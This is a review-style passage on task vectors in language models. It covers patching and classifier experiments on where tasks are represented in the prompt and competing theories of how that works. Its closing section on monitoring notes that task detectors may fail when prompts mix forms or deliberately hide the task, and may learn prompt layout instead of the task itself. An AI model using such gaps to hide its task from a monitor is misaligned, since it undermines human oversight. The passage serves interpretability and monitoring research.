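### When the task becomes transferable

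*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, a September 2025 study from Google DeepMind, tracked the model's representation of the task token by token through the prompt. Each prompt consisted of up to 32 examples, such as "Q: Germany" followed by "A: Berlin". The main experiments used the base versions of Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and the researchers repeated them on three Qwen3 models. The study included 14 tasks with short answers, ten with longer answers and six that combined different tasks.

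To test whether each token's state could make the model perform the task, they copied that state to the same token in a prompt that contained only a query, following Hendel and colleagues' method. To test whether the state identified the task, they trained simple linear classifiers on it to tell the 14 short-answer tasks apart.

Copying worked well at the colon just before the answer, but on most tasks it restored almost nothing at the "Q", the colon after it, the line break or the "A". The classifiers identified the task almost perfectly at all of these tokens once the prompt contained a complete example. Differences in vocabulary don't explain this, because accuracy stayed high among nine list tasks that used the same words. Classifiers can therefore identify the task almost anywhere in the prompt, but the form that copying can transfer appears before one answer, fades during the next question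 and returns before the next answer. On 12 of the 14 tasks, vectors from prompts with more examples worked better.

Some of the failures may come from where the researchers inserted the states. Moving the state from the colon after "Q" to the colon before the answer partly restored some tasks. In Qwen3, inserting the final colon's vector at several other tokens could also trigger the task. Classifiers trained only on the other tokens recognized the task at the final colon, perfectly for single-answer tasks and 75 to 81 per cent of the time for list operations. The signal that classifiers can read therefore overlaps with the one that can be transferred, and the task remains represented between answers.

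*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) also found that a task can be identified from a token's state even when replacing that state doesn't change the task. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a classifier identified the task with 100 per cent accuracy at the last token of the final example. Replacing that token's state with one from another task never switched the task, at any of 28 layers. Replacing the states of all the example answers at layer 8 switched it in 94 per cent of trials for one pair of tasks, but the average across 56 pairs was only 16.7 per cent.

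Cheng and Zhang conclude that the model spreads the task over the answers in the examples. But their failed patches don't contradict the earlier successes with single vectors, because the other examples remained in the prompt and still showed the original task. They also patched the last example or the start of the query, not the token just before the answer. Replacing every answer's state, meanwhile, comes close to giving the model a different set of examples.

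### Tasks with several parts

Two counting tasks were exceptions in Gemma 3, which had to say how many of three words were colours or how many were fruits. Even vectors from 32 examples restored less than half the accuracy the model reached with those examples in the prompt. The DeepMind researchers suggest that keeping a count requires processes that the model does not condense into one state. But Gemma's vectors worked better for giving the position of the colour in a list, which also seems to require keeping track of items. In Qwen3, the tasks that transferred poorly included English-to-French translation and picking the first of five words, so counting can't be the whole explanation.

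A single vector also covers only part of the task when the answer has several unrelated parts. In one task, the model had to turn "upper, Greece, artists" into "lower, Athens, artistes", using an antonym, a capital and a translation. The vector from the colon before the answer supported only the first part. The researchers then copied states from the commas in example prompts to the matching commas in the new answer. This made the next part correct in 20 to 46 per cent of cases, depending on the model, but later parts in less than 2 per cent. The colon's vector had almost no effect at the commas. One vector did support the full answer for some tasks that repeated one operation or rearranged a whole list. Yang and colleagues found separate heads for "country" and "capital" in two-step tasks, which also suggests that models can divide a task into parts.

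Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025), in *One Task Vector is not Enough*, tested single vectors on a much wider range of tasks. They built 3,096 tasks from a collection of written instructions and generated 30 input-output pairs for each. In Llama-3-8B, vectors from examples worked best around layer 15, but they worked well on only a small share of tasks. With a vector, the model correctly classified "World Cup football results" as sports, but when asked to categorize a banana, a pen and a shark, it only repeated the list in different orders. The answers, graded by another language model, generally scored higher for form than for correctness.

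To find out why single vectors fail, Tikhonov and colleagues had the model turn car descriptions into JSON records with a colour, a city and a model name. They compared the usual vector, taken from the arrow before the answer, with states from the matching tokens inside an example's answer. The table gives the average probability, in per cent, of the correct token over 100 descriptions.

| Token to predict | No vector | Vector from the arrow | State from the matching token |
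|---|---|---|---|
| Label "color" | 0 | 0 | 81 |
| The car's colour | 2 | 2 | 61 |
| Label "city" | 0 | 0 | 74 |
| The car's city | 54 | 55 | 93 |
| Label "model" | 4 | 4 | 42 |
| The car's model | 39 | 39 | 83 |

The labels are weak evidence for subtask vectors, because they are the same in every record and the copied state may just contain the next word. The values are better evidence, because a state recorded just before "green" helped the model write "red" for a red car, so it must have conveyed something like "give the colour". The arrow's vector was at a disadvantage because it was inserted many tokens before most of these predictions. But in the one case that Tikhonov and colleagues show in full, they also inserted the arrow's state at every later token, and it never produced the right continuation.

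Each of the 3,096 tasks still has its original instruction, so researchers could use the same collection to compare instructions with examples on more realistic tasks.

### A task vector as a blended example

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that a task vector acts like a single example, blended from all the examples in the prompt. They derived this from simplified transformers with linear attention. If the columns of $X$ and $Y$ hold the example inputs and outputs, and $\beta$ holds the blending weights, the state at the arrow contains the average-like pair $X\beta$ and $Y\beta$. A model that receives only this pair estimates the mapping from inputs to outputs as

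$$W' = (Y\beta)(X\beta)^{\top}.$$

This matrix has rank one, so every output is a multiple of the same vector, $Y\beta$. For a two-way task, such as changing "a" to "A" and "A" to "a", the matrix would have to satisfy $y=W'x$ and $x=W'y$. Both $x$ and $y$ would then be multiples of $Y\beta$, so $y=cx$ for some number $c$. Applying the matrix twice gives $x=c^2x$, so $c$ is 1 or −1. A single blended example can therefore represent copying or reversing a sign, but no other two-way mapping.

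The experiments mostly fit this prediction. In Llama-7B, a vector gave 91 per cent accuracy for capitalizing letters and 99 per cent for lowercasing them. When the task combined both directions, accuracy was 55 per cent with a vector and 100 per cent with ten examples. With the vector, the model usually produced the right letter but confused the cases. In Pythia-12B, another open model, average accuracy with a vector was 42 per cent on two-way tasks and 85 per cent on simple algorithmic ones.

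Part of the gap between 42 and 85 per cent arises because the two-way tasks are harder. With three examples in the prompt and no vector, Pythia-12B got 56 per cent on the two-way tasks and 82 per cent on the algorithmic ones. Vectors did about as well as three examples on algorithmic tasks but about 13 points worse on two-way tasks. Adding more vectors helped little. In Llama-13B with four examples in the prompt, accuracy on two-way tasks rose from 67 to 70 per cent with one vector, and to 73 per cent with a vector at every arrow.

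The failures may also have a simpler cause than rank. The researchers extract the vector after a query, and that query already determines which way the case should change. If it is a lower-case letter, the model may be preparing to capitalize by the time it reaches the arrow, and the vector would then work for about half of new queries. One could test this by checking whether the errors depend on the case of the letter used for extraction. The proof covers linear models, and the later layers of a real model are not linear.

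The theory doesn't cover instructions, which contain no input-output pairs to blend. Vectors from instructions also work, so it is incomplete as a general theory of task vectors. In the version published at ICLR 2026, Dong and colleagues describe the vector more loosely, as a representative example distilled from the originals. A model might turn an instruction into something like a typical example, but the linear theory doesn't explain how. A useful test would be a vector from the instruction "Switch the case of the letter". If it worked in both directions, from lowercase to uppercase and back, the limit would apply only to vectors built from examples.

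### A task vector as a belief about the task

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, offer an account that could include instructions. They trained small transformers on sequences from hidden sources, such as rolls of a biased die, where the model had to infer which die it was seeing. For dice from the training set, the state at step $t$ was approximately

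$$h_t\approx\mu_t+\sum_k\beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k+\nu_{s_t}.$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average state at that step, $\theta_k$ is the task vector for die $k$, and $\nu_{s_t}$ encodes the latest roll. The weights $\beta_{t,k}$ approximate the Bayesian probability of each die given the rolls so far. An instruction could in principle change these weights just as examples do, but Yan and colleagues did not train their models on written instructions or ordinary text.

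A stable vector appeared only under certain conditions. Models trained on enough different dice represented unfamiliar dice using directions nearly at right angles to the known task vectors. In another experiment, the hidden source was a string of brackets scattered among random tokens. No short summary of the past is enough to predict that sequence, and no stable task vector appeared. The die also affects every roll, so the model needs information about it at each token, whereas in a question-and-answer prompt the model needs the task mainly before an answer. This could explain why the task vector lasts with dice but comes and goes in question-and-answer prompts.

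### When an instruction takes effect

Bigoulaeva and colleagues found that instruction vectors form before the model reaches the query, which they call eager rather than just-in-time processing. The contrast with examples may be smaller than these terms suggest, because the two groups tested their vectors differently. Bigoulaeva and colleagues also inserted the vectors before the query, where later tokens could attend to them, while the DeepMind researchers mostly looked for states that worked at the same token they came from. The model could form a summary of an instruction early in the prompt and use it only later, when producing an answer.

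Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, measured the depth at which this information leaves the words that supply it. They gave three Llama models pairs of prompts that differed in a keyword, such as "first" or "last" in a request for a letter of "moonlight". Swapping the keyword's internal states between the two prompts usually changed the answer in early layers, but hardly ever after a certain depth. In the 8B model, swapping the final token's state began to work only after that depth, and less reliably, so the final token apparently didn't hold all the information that had left the keyword. In two of the three tasks, the keyword selects a fact from the prompt while the rule stays the same, so these results concern an instruction's details as much as the task.

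### Three pictures and how to test them

At least three explanations each fit part of this evidence. Examples and instructions may set the same task variable. They may instead use separate pathways that feed into the same later components, like the retrieval heads Yang and colleagues describe, which receive information from several sources. Or the model may rebuild the task from the prompt wherever it needs it.

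Patching between prompt types could help tell these apart. A researcher could take activity from a run with the instruction "Map a country to its capital city" and insert it into a prompt whose examples pair countries with currencies. If the model then gives the capital rather than the currency, the inserted activity has transferred the task.

| Picture | Where patching between prompt types should work | What switching parts off should do |
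|---|---|---|
| Common task variable | Wherever the variable is active, in both directions, about as well as within one prompt type | Removing the variable impairs both prompt types |
| Separate pathways, common readers | Poorly in the early pathways, well from the layer where they meet | Removing one pathway impairs one prompt type; removing a reader impairs both |
| Task rebuilt where needed | At matching moments, such as just before an answer, with an effect that fades afterwards | Removing the task at one token has little effect if the model can rebuild it later |

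A model could form the same representation of a task from instructions as from examples, yet rebuild it before every answer. So if patching a vector from one type of prompt into the other fails to transfer the task, the result is hard to interpret unless the same patch works between prompts of the same type. Without that control, the failure may only mean that the researcher chose a token where neither type of prompt produces a transferable vector.

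### What this means for monitoring

Based on their mismatched tests, Davidson and colleagues expect that a task detector built on one form of prompt may not work on another, especially when a prompt mixes forms or deliberately hides the task. They did not build a detector, and they acknowledge that their method may have missed a common representation.

Detecting a task could be easier than their results suggest, because a detector only has to identify the task, not make the model perform it. The DeepMind classifiers carried over from one token to another, and Bigoulaeva and colleagues' classifier worked across many rewordings of an instruction. But *Causality ≠ Invariance* found that function vectors group by layout, so a detector built on them might learn the layout of its training prompts instead of the task. The paper also selected heads that encode a concept consistently, and these look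 like a better starting point.

A detector could also report a task that the prompt describes but the model isn't carrying out, because the task remains readable at tokens where it has no transferable form. If an answer has several parts, the detector would need to check again at each boundary, because the state before the first part may not reveal the next one.

No published study appears to have trained a task detector on prompts with examples and tested it on prompts with instructions, or the reverse. Such a test should use the same queries and tokens for both kinds of prompt, and include prompts whose instruction and examples call for different tasks. Comparing the detector's output with the model's answer would then show whether the detector had identified the task the model carried out or only one mentioned in the prompt.
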